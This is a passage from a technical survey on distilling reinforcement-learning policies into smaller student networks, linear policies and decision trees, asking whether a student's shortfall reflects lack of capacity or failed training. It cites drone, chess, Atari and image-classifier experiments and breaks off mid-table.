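The radio students also show no sharp drop in performance. The largest lost 0.5% to 0.8% of the teacher's reward, the middle one 0.9% to 1.2%, and the smallest, at a thirtieth of the teacher's size, 1.7% to 2.2%. Performance was still declining gradually at that size, so the smallest workable student is probably even smaller.

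### What the scores leave out

Most published experiments that vary the student's size measure return. Spigler, for instance, distilled policies for Atari games, robot control and procedurally generated games into students with about a quarter as many weights as the teacher, the same number, and 3 to 7.5 times as many, and compared the students' average rewards.

The radio study also plotted how often the teacher and each student chose each of the 28 settings, and the plots nearly coincide. But two agents can choose each setting equally often and still use it in different states. The students' transmission errors ranged from 6.6% fewer than the teacher's to 6.5% more, which suggests that some choices did differ.

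The bound depends heavily on the missing figure for agreement between student and teacher. At 32 bits each, the student's 3,500 weights take 112,000 bits, about as many as a plain list of 23,000 choices among 28 settings. The distillation set had some 20 million states, so if the student matched the teacher in all of them, it would be a very short description of the teacher. If it disagreed in 1% of them, the corrections would take about 2.6 million bits, more than twenty times the length of the student. At 10%, they would take about 19 million. The study's rewards are not enough to determine which figure is closer.

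Agreement does put a limit on how much return a student can lose, though a loose one. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), which distils policies into logical rules, proves a theorem for a teacher that always takes its top action. Suppose the student disagrees with it in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of states, where each state counts according to how often the teacher visits it and early visits count more. If no single reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, the returns $J_T$ and $J_S$ of teacher and student satisfy

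$$|J_T - J_S| \;\le\; \frac{2R_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, returns lie between −100 and 100. A disagreement rate of 1% then allows a difference in return of up to 200, which is the whole range, so the bound guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 1 requires the student to disagree in no more than one state in 20,000. Most students do far better than this worst case, because most mistakes are harmless or easy to undo.

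There is no matching theorem in the other direction, as the two equally good routes through the grid in the introduction show.

A low training loss cannot replace either measurement. *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026) examines a mildly compressed robot policy that kept eight of the teacher's twelve transformer layers and 86% of its weights. Training was stable, and the student's internal activations stayed very close to the teacher's, with a loss of about 0.01, where 0 means identical directions. The policy still collapsed in closed-loop control, where each action affects what the robot observes next. The study did not separate the effects of removing layers from those of the training that followed, so either could have caused the collapse.

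### One student for a thousand teachers

One of the smallest students in this literature is a drone controller with 2,084 weights. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) sampled 1,000 simulated quadrotors with masses from 20 grams to 5 kilograms, trained a separate teacher to fly each one, and distilled all the teachers into this one student. The student had to predict the motor commands of each quadrotor's teacher without any direct information about which quadrotor it was flying.

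It can do so because it is recurrent: it carries information from one step to the next, here in 16 numbers. If a burst of thrust lifts the aircraft quickly, the aircraft must be powerful for its weight, and the student can adjust its next commands. Eschmann and colleagues fitted a linear formula that recovers the thrust-to-weight ratio from those 16 numbers. On flights not used for the fit, the formula explained about 95% of the variation in this ratio across aircraft.

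To choose the student's size, the researchers tested several versions on seven simulated quadrotors that were not among the 1,000. They plotted the computation each version needed against how long it kept the aircraft within safe limits. They chose a relatively small version that uses less than a tenth of the computing power of even the weakest flight controller they tested. The figure of 2,084 is a compromise between performance and computation, and a smaller student might also fly. Flight time is also a coarse measure, because any student that stays up for the whole episode gets the top score, however badly it holds its position.

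The student then flew ten real aircraft weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms. On figure-eight courses of 5.5 seconds per loop, it stayed within about 0.2 metres of the target path on average. On one small aircraft, the Crazyflie, its error was 0.19 metres, compared with 0.17 metres for a policy the same group had earlier trained for that aircraft alone. The student also coped with gusts of wind, blows from a tool and mismatched propellers.

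The student performed worse on aircraft further outside the training range. No training aircraft had a thrust-to-weight ratio above 5, but one simulated test aircraft had a ratio of about 12. The student kept it stable but made substantial errors in altitude. When the researchers capped the same aircraft's ratio at 5, tracking was excellent. Any claim that 2,084 weights are enough is therefore incomplete without the range of aircraft it covers.

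This result bounds the complexity of one policy that adapts to many aircraft, not the complexity of any single teacher's policy. Each teacher flies only one aircraft and observes its motor speeds and the force of the wind. The student observes neither and has to work out what it is flying in its first moments, so its commands will differ from the teacher's. The tests compared flights rather than commands. A single teacher's policy might be simpler than the student's, since it does not have to identify the aircraft, or it might contain details that the student's policy leaves out.

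Each teacher was only a little more than three times the student's size, so most of the compression comes from merging a thousand teachers into one student. This works because the teachers all solve nearly the same problem. Policies with less in common need a larger student. When Rusu and colleagues merged their ten Atari teachers, they used a student of 6.8 million weights, four times the size of one teacher. It averaged 89.3% of the teachers' scores but reached only 31.8% in Space Invaders.

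### Sweeps that look at actions

A few studies do compare choices, though in the best-known ones the student copies a hand-built program instead of a trained network. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish 16 as the teacher. Stockfish searches possible continuations before it moves. The students, which do not search, learned to predict its evaluations of moves in positions from ten million human games.

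The researchers tested three sizes on 10,000 chess puzzles, where a student gets credit only if it finds every move of the solution. They also ran a tournament with Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means winning roughly 91% of the available points:

| Player | Puzzles solved | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| Student, 9 million weights | 88.9% | 2025 |
| Student, 136 million weights | 94.5% | 2259 |
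| Student, 270 million weights | 95.4% | 2299 |
| Stockfish 16, as used for teaching | 99.8% | 2711 |

Making the student thirty times larger closed 60% of the gap in puzzles but only 40% in rating, and the last doubling added less than a percentage point in puzzles. The largest student plays at grandmaster level against people online but still does not fully reproduce its teacher's play. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that better architectures or training may help more than further growth. The gap may remain partly because a network does a fixed amount of computation per move, while Stockfish had 50 milliseconds to examine each legal move.

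Agreement between student and teacher is harder to reach in ordinary positions, where several moves may be almost equally good, than in puzzles, which usually have one clearly best move. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement on about 62,000 positions, with Stockfish as the teacher. A student of about seven million weights chose Stockfish's move 22.1% of the time after training on 10,000 games and 36.6% after 100,000. A version that also learned to predict how the game would continue was fairly strong, but it still chose Stockfish's move only 48.7% of the time.

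Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) measured both actions and return over a much wider range of sizes in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*. They trained agents on eight Atari games and copied each into students with 1,000 to 5 million weights. On held-out play, they measured a loss that falls as the student gives more probability to the teacher's actions.

Among the best students for each amount of computation in these games, a lower loss reliably meant a higher score. In seven of the eight games, the best students earned as much as the teacher. The exception was again Space Invaders, where Tuyls and colleagues think they did not use enough computation. If they are right, it is more likely that the poor Space Invaders scores in the older experiment were partly a training failure.

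In NetHack, a long and highly random dungeon game, the best network size depended on whether the student was judged by how well it predicted the teacher's actions or by how many points it scored. The teacher was AutoAscend, a hand-written, rule-based program. According to the fitted trends, the best size for 40 billion training samples was 138 million weights for predicting AutoAscend's actions and 32 million for scoring points.

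The best NetHack student scored 7,784 points, while its teacher, the program AutoAscend, averaged about 17,300. This gap does not show that AutoAscend's policy is too complex for such a network, because a student of any size will fail if it lacks information the teacher uses. AutoAscend keeps track of events far in the past, and students predicted its actions better when they could look back over as many as 4,096 steps. They also improved when they could see the character's inventory, which AutoAscend uses and earlier students often lacked.

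### From policies to tasks

Some researchers use network size to measure the difficulty of a task instead of the complexity of a particular agent. In *Measuring the Complexity of Domains Used to Evaluate AI Systems*, Pereyda and Holder (2021) define a task's complexity by the smallest policy that reaches a given score. In 2018, they had searched directly for the smallest network that earned 95% of the maximum score on each task. They later criticised this method because the answer depends on how well the search works and each measurement came from a single search.

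Their newer definition combines the smallest sizes for all possible scores, so there is no need to pick a threshold like 95%. In practice, they estimate this by training a random collection of networks with different numbers of layers and units, fitting a straight line to their sizes and scores, and taking the area under the line, without searching for the smallest network.

Four of Pereyda and Holder's five tasks were image-classification datasets. The fifth was cart-pole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. To make this a classification task too, they ran a trained agent and used its actions as the correct labels, so the networks that learned these labels were students of that agent, as in distillation. Cart-pole came out as the easiest of the five, and its estimated complexity rose as they increased the force of each push from 1 to 20 units.

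The cart-pole figure, however, depends on the agent's policy as well as the task. A second agent could balance the pole just as well with a more erratic pattern of pushes, which would be harder for a student to learn. The method also gives only relative scores, scaled so that the five tasks add up to one, so it doesn't provide a number of weights to use as a bound.

### The training budget

Pereyda and Holder gave every network in their collection the same amount of training, which can distort a comparison between sizes. When Tuyls and colleagues fixed the total amount of computation and varied the number of weights, the loss followed a U-shaped curve. Very small students lacked capacity, and very large ones used so much computation per sample that they trained on too few samples. The number of weights that gave the lowest loss grew with the computation budget. In NetHack, it rose about fourfold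 when the budget rose tenfold.

A student's failure at one training budget is weak evidence of what it could do at another. A network that is too small to be the best choice for a given budget may still match the teacher if it trains longer.

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, report a much more abrupt drop. Their method learns a reward function that distinguishes the expert's behaviour from the student's, and trains the student to score well on it rather than to copy actions state by state. On a simulated two-legged walker, a student with two layers of 1,024 units reached a return of about 4,170, compared with the expert's 4,637. With two layers of 256 units, roughly a fifteenth of the weights, the return fell to 705. Halving the width of the network that represents the reward had little effect, with a return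 of about 4,110.

Li and colleagues take this to support their claim that rewards are typically simpler than policies. But they tried only one smaller policy network and kept the rest of the set-up fixed. Ordinary reinforcement learning regularly produces policies that walk well in this simulator with two layers of 256 units, so probably the smaller network was large enough for a walking policy and training failed to find the weights.

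## Experiments that keep the size and change the training

If training decides whether a student succeeds, networks of the same size and shape should get very different results from different training methods. *Efficiently Learning Small Policies for Locomotion and Manipulation* (Hegde and Sukhatme, 2022) makes this comparison on nine simulated robot tasks. In five, a legged robot has to move forward, and in the other four, an arm has to reach a point or bring an object to one.

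Each small network was trained in three ways. Behaviour cloning trains it on the recorded actions of a teacher, here a network with two layers of 256 units. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses no teacher. The third method uses a hypernetwork, a large network that takes in a description of the small network's layers and outputs the small network's weights. Reinforcement learning trains the hypernetwork to produce policies that earn more reward.

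One hypernetwork per task covered 4,680 layouts, with up to four layers of 4 to 512 units each. Hegde and Sukhatme picked the smallest layout that earned at least 90% of the best result and trained the same layout by the other two methods. These are the averages over five runs, as returns for the legged robots and success rates for the arm:

| Task | Weights | Teacher | Cloning | Reinforcement learning | Hypernetwork |
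|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,564 | 4,343 | −2,985 | 5,180 | 5,226 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,790 | 7,704 | −1,582 | 6,879 | 8,380 |
| Walker2d | 658 | 4,517 | 814 | 3,656 | 3,826 |
| Hopper | 187 | 3,360 | 1,175 | 3,468 | 3,335 |
| Humanoid | 3,721 | 6,034 | 4,888 | 5,419 | 5,371 |
| Reach | 132 | 100% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Slide | 8,692 | 86% | 12% | 76% | 74% |
| Push | 2,460 | 62% | 20% | 31% | 81% |
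| Pick and place | 824 | 93% | 4% | 98% | 91% |

On Ant, a four-legged robot, the cloned network's penalties for energy use and other things outweighed any reward it earned for moving forward. A network of the same size, 3,564 weights, beat its 96,520-weight teacher when trained by either of the other methods. Someone who had tried only cloning would have concluded that the network was far too small. The gap was smallest on Humanoid, where cloning scored about 10% below the other two methods.

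The successful networks, however, learned from rewards and were not trained to imitate the teacher, so they may walk with a different gait. The Ant result therefore shows that 3,564 weights can hold a policy with the teacher's return, but it doesn't show whether they can hold the teacher's own policy. Cloning could have failed because that policy needs more weights, or because of the recorded data. Hegde and Sukhatme also tried to distil the teachers with offline reinforcement learning, which likewise learns from recorded experience, and got poor results after repeated searches for better settings. Both methods that let the small network act in the simulator did much better, perhaps because they trained it on the states that its own mistakes lead to.

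The Push task gives cleaner evidence because its comparison does not involve copying. Ordinary reinforcement learning and the hypernetwork used the same reward and the same layout, but succeeded 31% and 81% of the time, respectively. Since a network with this layout can succeed 81% of the time, the 31% is a training failure. Results also varied widely between runs of ordinary reinforcement learning, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points.

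The hypernetwork is much larger than the policies it produces, and training it took about five times as long as training a single policy. Neither its size nor its training time counts towards the bound, because the 2,460 weights it produces describe the policy on their own.

Even with one training method, more weights do not always help. Hegde and Sukhatme used reinforcement learning to train two networks on HalfCheetah, one with 1,666 weights in layers of 40 and 20 units, and one with 1,030 weights in layers of 16, 8, 32 and 8 units. The smaller network did significantly better. They then tried to predict performance from an estimate of how many randomly placed points a network can label in every possible way, rather than from the number of weights. Under a random limit on size, the layout with the highest estimate came closer to the best available result than the largest layout did in eight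 of the nine tasks, and tied in the other. The gains were small, at most six percentage points.

### The small Atari students again

Changing the training procedure also improved the worst result of the original Atari sweep, in which a student with 61,954 weights got only 20.9% of its teacher's score in Space Invaders. In *Real-time Policy Distillation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun and Fazli trained students of the same three sizes while the teacher was still learning, and their smallest student reached 94.2%.

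They added a reward term to the student's loss. Suppose the teacher takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. The student's loss is then

$$L = L_{\text{KL}} + \bigl(r + \gamma\, q^S(s',a') - q^S(s,a)\bigr)^2,$$

where $a'$ is the action that the teacher rates highest in $s'$. (Slightly older copies of the two networks supply $a'$ and the value of $q^S(s',a')$.) The KL term is the distillation loss, and the squared term is the ordinary DQN loss, which makes the student's values consistent with the rewards in the game. Sun and Fazli call it self-learning and expect it to help most where the teacher's guidance is poor.

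A student trained this way can match the teacher's score without copying the teacher, so the 94.2% figure measures only return. It still suggests that the earlier Space Invaders student failed for some reason other than having too few weights.

Sun and Fazli offer the comparison with the earlier sweep only as a rough reference because they trained for many fewer epochs. Each percentage is also relative to a different teacher's score. If their teacher played Space Invaders worse than the original teacher, 94% of its score was easier to reach. They divided the student's best score in the run by the teacher's best, so one lucky evaluation of the student could raise the percentage. Their method also did not help in every game. The smallest student dropped from 107.9% to 55.5% in Q\*bert and from 75.2% to 47.6% in Beamrider.

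Their comparison of two losses avoids most of these problems. The usual KL divergence heavily penalizes a student that gives little probability to an action the teacher makes likely, so the student spreads its probability over several actions. The reverse divergence swaps the roles of the two networks and lets the student concentrate on one action. Switching to the reverse divergence raised the smallest student's score from 69.5% to 101.2% of the teacher's in Breakout and from 97.7% to 124.0% in Ms. Pacman. If a match means 95% of the teacher's score, 61,954 weights are enough for Breakout only with the reverse divergence.

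Sun and Fazli also tried a student with 1.7% of the teacher's weights, or about 29,000, on three games. Its best scores were 96.0% in Ms. Pacman, 94.2% in Space Invaders and 92.1% in Breakout. Its average scores over the last ten epochs were 79.1%, 86.0% and 100.4%, respectively.

### Copies that certainly exist

For most teachers, nobody knows whether a student of a given size can match them. A student with the teacher's architecture certainly can, since the teacher's weights would make it a perfect copy. Stanton and colleagues used this fact to isolate training failures. They distilled ResNet-20, an image classifier, into another network with the same architecture, using CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. They also replaced a type of layer that can make networks with identical weights give different answers.

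After 300 epochs, or passes through the training images, the student agreed with its teacher on 78.95% of those images. After 5,000 epochs it agreed on 83.3%, and only about two points of that gain came after the first 1,000. Switching to Adam, another common optimizer, lowered agreement.

They then moved the student's starting point towards the answer. If $\theta_T$ is the teacher's final set of weights and $\theta_R$ is a random one, the student started from

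$$\theta_0 = \lambda\theta_T + (1-\lambda)\theta_R.$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or below, training still ended in a poor solution. At 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Starting from the teacher's initial weights did not help, with 77.1% agreement on new images compared with 77.2% from a random start.

If someone measured this teacher's complexity by distillation and required 95% agreement, no student of the teacher's size would pass from a random start, so the smallest student found would be larger than the teacher. Its size would be a valid upper bound on the teacher's complexity but a useless one, because the teacher's own size is already a smaller upper bound. Starting near the teacher's weights would not solve this problem for smaller students, because they cannot hold those weights.

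Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023) found a way around the problem for small networks in *Expand-and-Cluster*. They built teachers with one hidden layer of known width and trained students to reproduce the teachers' outputs exactly. For a teacher with four hidden neurons, they trained 20 students with four neurons each, using a solver precise enough to tell whether a student was stuck or just improving slowly. All 20 got stuck before matching the teacher exactly.

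Wider students came much closer to matching the teacher. In a wide network, several neurons can jointly reproduce one teacher neuron, and as width increases, the number of perfect solutions grows much faster than the number of imperfect solutions where training can get stuck. The method therefore trains several students that are too wide and then shrinks them. Neurons that correspond to the teacher's recur across students, while superfluous ones differ from student to student, so clustering the neurons by their incoming weights identifies the recurring ones. Merging each of these clusters into a single neuron and adjusting the weights gives a small network.

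For the teacher above, this method recovered a perfect copy with four neurons, a width at which all 20 direct attempts had failed. Starting from students four times as wide as the teacher, it recovered 118 of 150 teachers, 111 of them at exactly the right width. Most failures were on teachers with many neurons relative to their number of inputs, and Martinelli and colleagues think longer training would recover those too.

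The method also worked on networks trained to recognise digits, though it usually left a few percent too many neurons. Three standard pruning methods, which remove weights or units from a trained network, could not reach the teacher's size while still matching it closely. Martinelli and colleagues suspect that gradual shrinking gets the search stuck. Their method needs the teacher's numerical outputs, not just its top choice, and so far it takes too much computation to use on large networks.

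Pruned agents give similar evidence that the starting weights matter. To make a "winning ticket", researchers train a network, remove its smallest weights and reset the rest to their starting values before training again. *Playing the lottery with rewards and multiple languages* (2019) reports that winning tickets outperformed random tickets on cart-pole and two other simple control tasks. Random tickets are just as sparse, but their remaining weights and starting values are chosen at random.

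### The argument for capacity

Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, came to the opposite conclusion, that small students cannot mimic large teachers because they lack capacity. They kept the student fixed and made the teacher larger. The teachers became more accurate, but after a point the students became less so. To find out why, they counted how often student and teacher disagreed. These are the results for a 16-layer student and teachers of the same depth on CIFAR-10:

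| Teacher's width relative to the student's | Disagreement on training images | Disagreement on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.70% | 6.32% |
| 4 times | 1.69% | 6.52% |
| 6 times | 1.94% | 6.91% |
| 8 times | 1.69% | 7.01% |

Cho and Hariharan stress that the students matched the largest teachers worst, which is true on new images. On the training images, the student matched the widest teacher as well as it matched the narrowest. For a 28-layer student, disagreement on the training images was only slightly higher with the widest teacher, at 0.31% compared with 0.23%, or about 40 more images out of 50,000. If these students had been too small for their teachers, they should have had trouble matching them on the training images too. The figures fit better with students that had enough weights but too few examples to learn how the larger teacher behaves on other images.

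Their evidence from ImageNet, a much larger image collection, is hard to interpret. They compared the distillation loss across teachers, but their loss includes the teacher's uncertainty, so it is above zero even for a perfect copy and differs between teachers for reasons unrelated to the student. In one set of runs, the student whose teacher had the same architecture had the highest training loss, 2.9. The students with larger teachers had losses of about 1.4 and 1.6.

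Stopping the teacher's training early made it a better teacher, which is a stronger point in their favour. With a teacher of 3 million weights and a student of 0.17 million, cutting the teacher's training from 200 epochs to 50 raised the teacher's error from 4.3% to 5.4% but lowered the student's from 8.8% to 8.0%. Cho and Hariharan argue that the briefly trained teacher computes a function the student can match. That function could need fewer weights or be easier to find by training, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

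Both explanations may be partly right. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues distilled language models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). They too found that a better teacher can eventually produce a worse student, and in every case the divergence between student and teacher grew as the teacher improved. They attribute this to a gap in learning capacity, which includes both the functions a network can represent and how well training finds good ones.

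Their results also count against the teacher's size as the explanation. Among teachers that predicted text equally well, differences in the number of weights and the amount of training text did not help predict how well the student would do. So a small teacher with long training and a larger one with less training are equally good teachers if they predict text equally well.

### Longer training

Training the ResNet-20 student for 5,000 epochs improved it little, but some students keep improving for far longer than researchers usually train them. Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, distilled a large image classifier into ResNet-50, which needs about a tenth of the computation. On a set of 1,020 flower photographs, the student's accuracy was 77.5% after 1,000 epochs, 92.8% after 10,000, 95.5% after 100,000 and 96.9% after a million, compared with the teacher's 97.8%.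 If matching the teacher means coming within three points of its accuracy, the same network falls short after 10,000 epochs but matches it after 100,000.

On three other datasets, the student matched or slightly outperformed its teacher. On ImageNet, it was still improving slowly after 9,600 epochs, with an accuracy of 82.3% compared with the teacher's 83.0%. *VanillaKD* (2023) reports the same pattern with other networks, such as a small vision transformer whose accuracy rose from 81.4% after 300 epochs to 84.3% after 4,800.

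All these figures are accuracies, not agreement rates. Stanton and colleagues tried many of the same measures and found that accuracy improved but a large difference in predictions remained.

Short runs can also favour a method that does worse in long ones. Beyer and colleagues started some ImageNet students from weights already trained on other images. After 30 epochs these students were well ahead of those started from random weights, with 77.5% accuracy against 73.9%, but after 4,800 epochs they were behind, with 81.5% against 82.2%. The optimizer also affects how much training a student needs. With Shampoo, a student reached 81.4% in 1,200 epochs, about the same as with Adam after 4,800.

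A small network has a further handicap when an agent learns from rewards, because the agent has to find good behaviour before the network can learn it. Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025), in *NFQ2.0*, studied this with a real cart and pole. The pole starts hanging down, so the agent has to swing it up before balancing it. A network with hidden layers of 256, 256 and 100 units found its best policy after 93 episodes on average. A network with two layers of 20 units needed 424 episodes in one run and 472 in another. For about 200 of these episodes, it was stuck in what they call the windmill, spinning the pole round instead of catching it at the top.

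The small network's best policies balanced the pole as steadily as the large one's but took 79 and 85 control steps to swing it up, compared with 59 to 72 for the large one. To see whether size was the cause, Lange and colleagues first trained a small network on the recorded data of a successful run by the large one, then let it explore. It swung the pole up in 69 steps and at its best balanced it more steadily than the large network had. The slower swing-up therefore came mostly from exploration and training. Many of their other experiments ended after 200 episodes, when the small network would have looked incapable of the task.

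This student learned from the recorded states, actions and costs, and did not have to imitate the large network. The result therefore gives no evidence on whether two layers of 20 units could represent the large network's exact policy.

### Data and losses

Some failures would occur even with a student of unlimited capacity. *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (Zhao and Zhu, 2024) proves this for a student that is a table with an entry for every state and action. Such a table can represent any policy, so any failure must come from the data or the loss.

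Let there be $S$ states and $A$ actions, and let the student see $n$ randomly drawn states. The error is half the sum of the differences between the student's and teacher's action probabilities, averaged over states. If the student sees only which action the teacher took, the worst-case error shrinks in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{SA}{n}}.$$

If the student is trained on all the teacher's action probabilities in each sampled state, the error shrinks in proportion to $S/n$. With 1,000 states, 18 actions and a target error of 0.01, and leaving out constant factors, the student then needs 100,000 samples, compared with 180 million when it is trained only on the teacher's sampled actions. This advantage depends on the teacher's randomness, because if the teacher always takes the same action in a given state, the probabilities add no information beyond the action.

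A badly chosen loss can make the student fail no matter how much data it has. Suppose the student is trained on the teacher's actions, each paired with the probability the teacher gave it. A natural-looking loss multiplies the usual penalty, $-\log p_S(a\mid s)$, by that probability. Zhao and Zhu show that the student then converges to probabilities proportional to the squares of the teacher's. If the teacher goes right 60% of the time and left 40%, the student would go right 69% of the time. A larger student would have the same bias. A squared error on the log probabilities avoids it.

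With real networks, more varied data cover more of the teacher's function but also make it harder to fit. When Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 synthetic images to the distillation data, agreement on new images improved, but the student, again identical in architecture to its teacher, matched it on only 95% of the training data. When they combined several kinds of image distortion, agreement on the training data fell to 60%, though that student still agreed with its teacher on new images more often than students trained with milder distortions. A larger set of distillation states can therefore make a network look too small when only the training has become harder.

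The student's accuracy also depends on whether the teacher sees the same version of each image. To save computation, many researchers run the teacher once on each image, then reuse the stored output while the student trains on random crops. Beyer and colleagues found that students trained this way on ImageNet peaked at 78.1% accuracy, then fell to 77.0% after 9,600 epochs. When teacher and student saw the same cropped and blended images, the same student reached 82.3%. On the flower photographs, using stored outputs gave a much lower training loss but a worse student.

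### Telling the two kinds of failure apart

A training failure can be proved by finding weights that let the student copy its teacher, as Martinelli and colleagues did for their teacher with four neurons. Proving a capacity failure is harder because the argument must cover every possible setting of the weights. This is possible in simple cases such as the corridor from the introduction, where the one-number student takes the same action in every cell, so no training could make it copy an agent that goes left in one cell and right in another. Such arguments are rarely available for larger networks, and researchers have to rely on circumstantial evidence.

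A useful first step is to measure action agreement separately on the distillation states and on new states of the same kind. If the student matches the trained policy on the distillation states but not on the new ones, it has enough capacity for the distillation states, and the disagreement suggests too little data. If it also fails on the distillation states, the student may be too small, or training may not have found suitable weights.

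The obvious next step is to train for longer and from several random starts. An improvement proves that the earlier result was a training failure. A lack of improvement is only weak evidence that the student is too small, because the ResNet-20 student levelled off far below full agreement and all 20 of the four-neuron students failed, although a perfect copy existed in both cases. A more informative experiment is to train a larger student than necessary until it matches, and then compress it. If the compressed network still matches at a size where direct training failed, the failure was not due to a lack of capacity.

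Another check uses the failed student as a teacher. Suppose a student with 30,000 weights agrees with a large teacher in 90% of the distillation states. A researcher can train a second network of the same shape, from a new random start, to copy the first student on the same states. A perfect copy is possible because the second network could have the same weights as the first. If the second network also reaches only 90%, the training method alone causes a shortfall that large, and there is no reason to blame the student's size. If it reaches 99.9%, capacity becomes a more likely explanation for the original failure, though not a certain one, because the first student's policy was itself produced by this kind of training and may be easier to find than the teacher's.

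Rusu and colleagues came close to this check with their full-size Atari students, but they reported scores, not agreement with the teacher. Even the full-size student trained with squared error fell far short of the teacher in Breakout, so a smaller student's failure there with that loss would not show that it was too small.

Scaling laws offer a way to estimate how much of a shortfall would remain with unlimited data. For models trained directly on text, Busbridge and colleagues use the formula

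$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $L$ is the prediction loss, $N$ the number of weights, $D$ the amount of training data and $E$ the loss that no model can avoid. The other letters are constants fitted to many training runs. As $D$ grows, the term with $B$ disappears and the term with $A$ remains, which is the part due to the network's size. One could fit a similar curve to an agent's students, with their disagreement with the teacher in place of $L$. A student whose predicted disagreement falls within the tolerance as $D$ grows probably failed for lack of training. If the curve levels off above the tolerance, the student may be too small, but the fitted curve describes what one training method achieves at each size, and a better method could lower it.

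## Comparisons between kinds of student

Almost every student so far has been an ordinary neural network, but a student can also be a linear formula, a set of rules or a program with a loop. A policy that needs thousands of weights in one form may need only a few dozen numbers in another, so the size of the smallest student depends on which forms a researcher allows.

### Six neurons and a dictionary

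In *Playing Atari with Six Neurons*, Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux (2018) trained some of the smallest networks that play Atari games from the screen. Each network has a single layer with one neuron per joystick action, so it has six neurons in some games and eighteen in others. It takes the action whose neuron has the highest output. A separate encoder first turns each screen into a short list of zeros and ones, and the network receives this list instead of the screen.

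The encoder shrinks the screen to 70 by 80 grey pixels and finds the most similar image in a dictionary of small images. It writes a 1 in that image's place on the list and subtracts the image from the screen. It repeats this with what is left until little remains or it reaches a maximum number of images. The dictionary starts empty, and when encoding leaves too much of a training screen, the remainder becomes a new dictionary image. In one Q\*bert run, the first dictionary image showed the background, and later ones showed the lit cubes, the player's character and an enemy.

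Each neuron receives the encoder's list, the previous outputs of all the neurons and a constant. With 40 images in the dictionary, a six-neuron network therefore has 6 × (40 + 6 + 1) = 282 weights. The dictionary holds 40 × 5,600 = 224,000 pixel values, about 800 times as many. Cuccu and colleagues report that dictionaries usually grew to 30–50 images (168,000–280,000 values), and to more than 100 in games with many small moving parts.

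The smallest Atari student of Rusu and colleagues had 61,954 weights, including those that process the image. It stores fewer numbers than the six-neuron agent, whose dictionary holds 224,000 pixels. The two are close in bits, because the dictionary takes 1.8 million at eight bits per pixel and the student takes 2.0 million at 32 bits per weight. The dictionary would probably compress further, because most of its images are largely blank.

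Cuccu and colleagues leave the dictionary out of their count because they want to know how complex the decisions are once the encoder has processed the image. They argue that the encoder is too simple to contribute to those decisions. That is a reasonable question, but their count does not bound the complexity of a policy that goes from screens to actions, because the 282 weights alone are not enough to reproduce the agent's actions.

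The agents beat a network of about 650 neurons from earlier work in four of ten games, including Phoenix, where they scored 4,600 points to its 4,041. But in Kangaroo, they scored 1,200 to its 11,200. Training was very short, with games cut off after 200 decisions, so longer runs might do better.

Cuccu and colleagues evolved these networks rather than training them to copy a teacher. They drew many sets of weights at random, played the game with each set, and shifted the next draw towards the sets that scored well. The networks' sizes therefore bound only the complexity of some policy that earns those scores.

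### Linear policies

In simulated robot tasks the agent receives measurements, such as joint angles and speeds, so it needs no encoder. The simplest useful policy there is linear. If $s$ is the list of measurements, the agent's list of joint forces is

$$a = Ks + b,$$

where $K$ is a table of weights and $b$ a list of constants. HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, has 17 measurements and six joints, so its linear policy has 17 × 6 + 6 = 108 weights. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, credit Mania and colleagues (2018) with showing that linear policies can solve tasks of this type.

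In *Structured Control Nets for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srouji, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2018) tested how much a linear policy improves when the output of a small nonlinear network is added to its own. With a single layer of 16 units in the nonlinear network, the combined policy was on average 15.6% of the size of the usual network with two layers of 64 units across six simulated robots, and it generally earned as much reward or more. A linear policy alone solved the tasks "to a reasonable degree", but the combination did much better in most of them.

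These policies also learned from rewards, so a copy of a particular teacher may still need a larger student. Some teachers provably have no good linear copy. For example, if a teacher pushes harder the further a pole leans, up to a maximum force, its response is a straight line that goes flat at both ends, which no choice of $K$ and $b$ can reproduce. This is a limit on the capacity of linear policies only, since a network with two units can copy the response exactly.

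### Decision trees

A decision tree compares one input at a time with a threshold, following one of two branches after each comparison until it reaches a leaf that names an action. Both comparisons and leaves count as nodes. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) distil networks into such trees because a computer can check a tree's behaviour far more easily than a network's.

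The VIPER algorithm starts by recording the teacher's play and fitting a decision tree to it. The tree then plays, and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each state the tree reaches. VIPER adds these states and actions to the data, fits a new tree and repeats the process, 80 times for Pong. Finally, it keeps the best tree.

So far this is a standard method called DAgger. VIPER's addition is to draw training states in proportion to how much a mistake could cost,

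$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of following the teacher from state $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ the value of taking action $a$ first. In the seventh cell of the corridor from the introduction, the weight is 0.980 − 0.961, or about 0.02. If going left there led off a cliff and earned nothing, the weight would be 0.98 and VIPER would draw the state about fifty times as often.

Bastani and colleagues obtained these trees:

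| Task | Nodes | Tree's return | Teacher's return |
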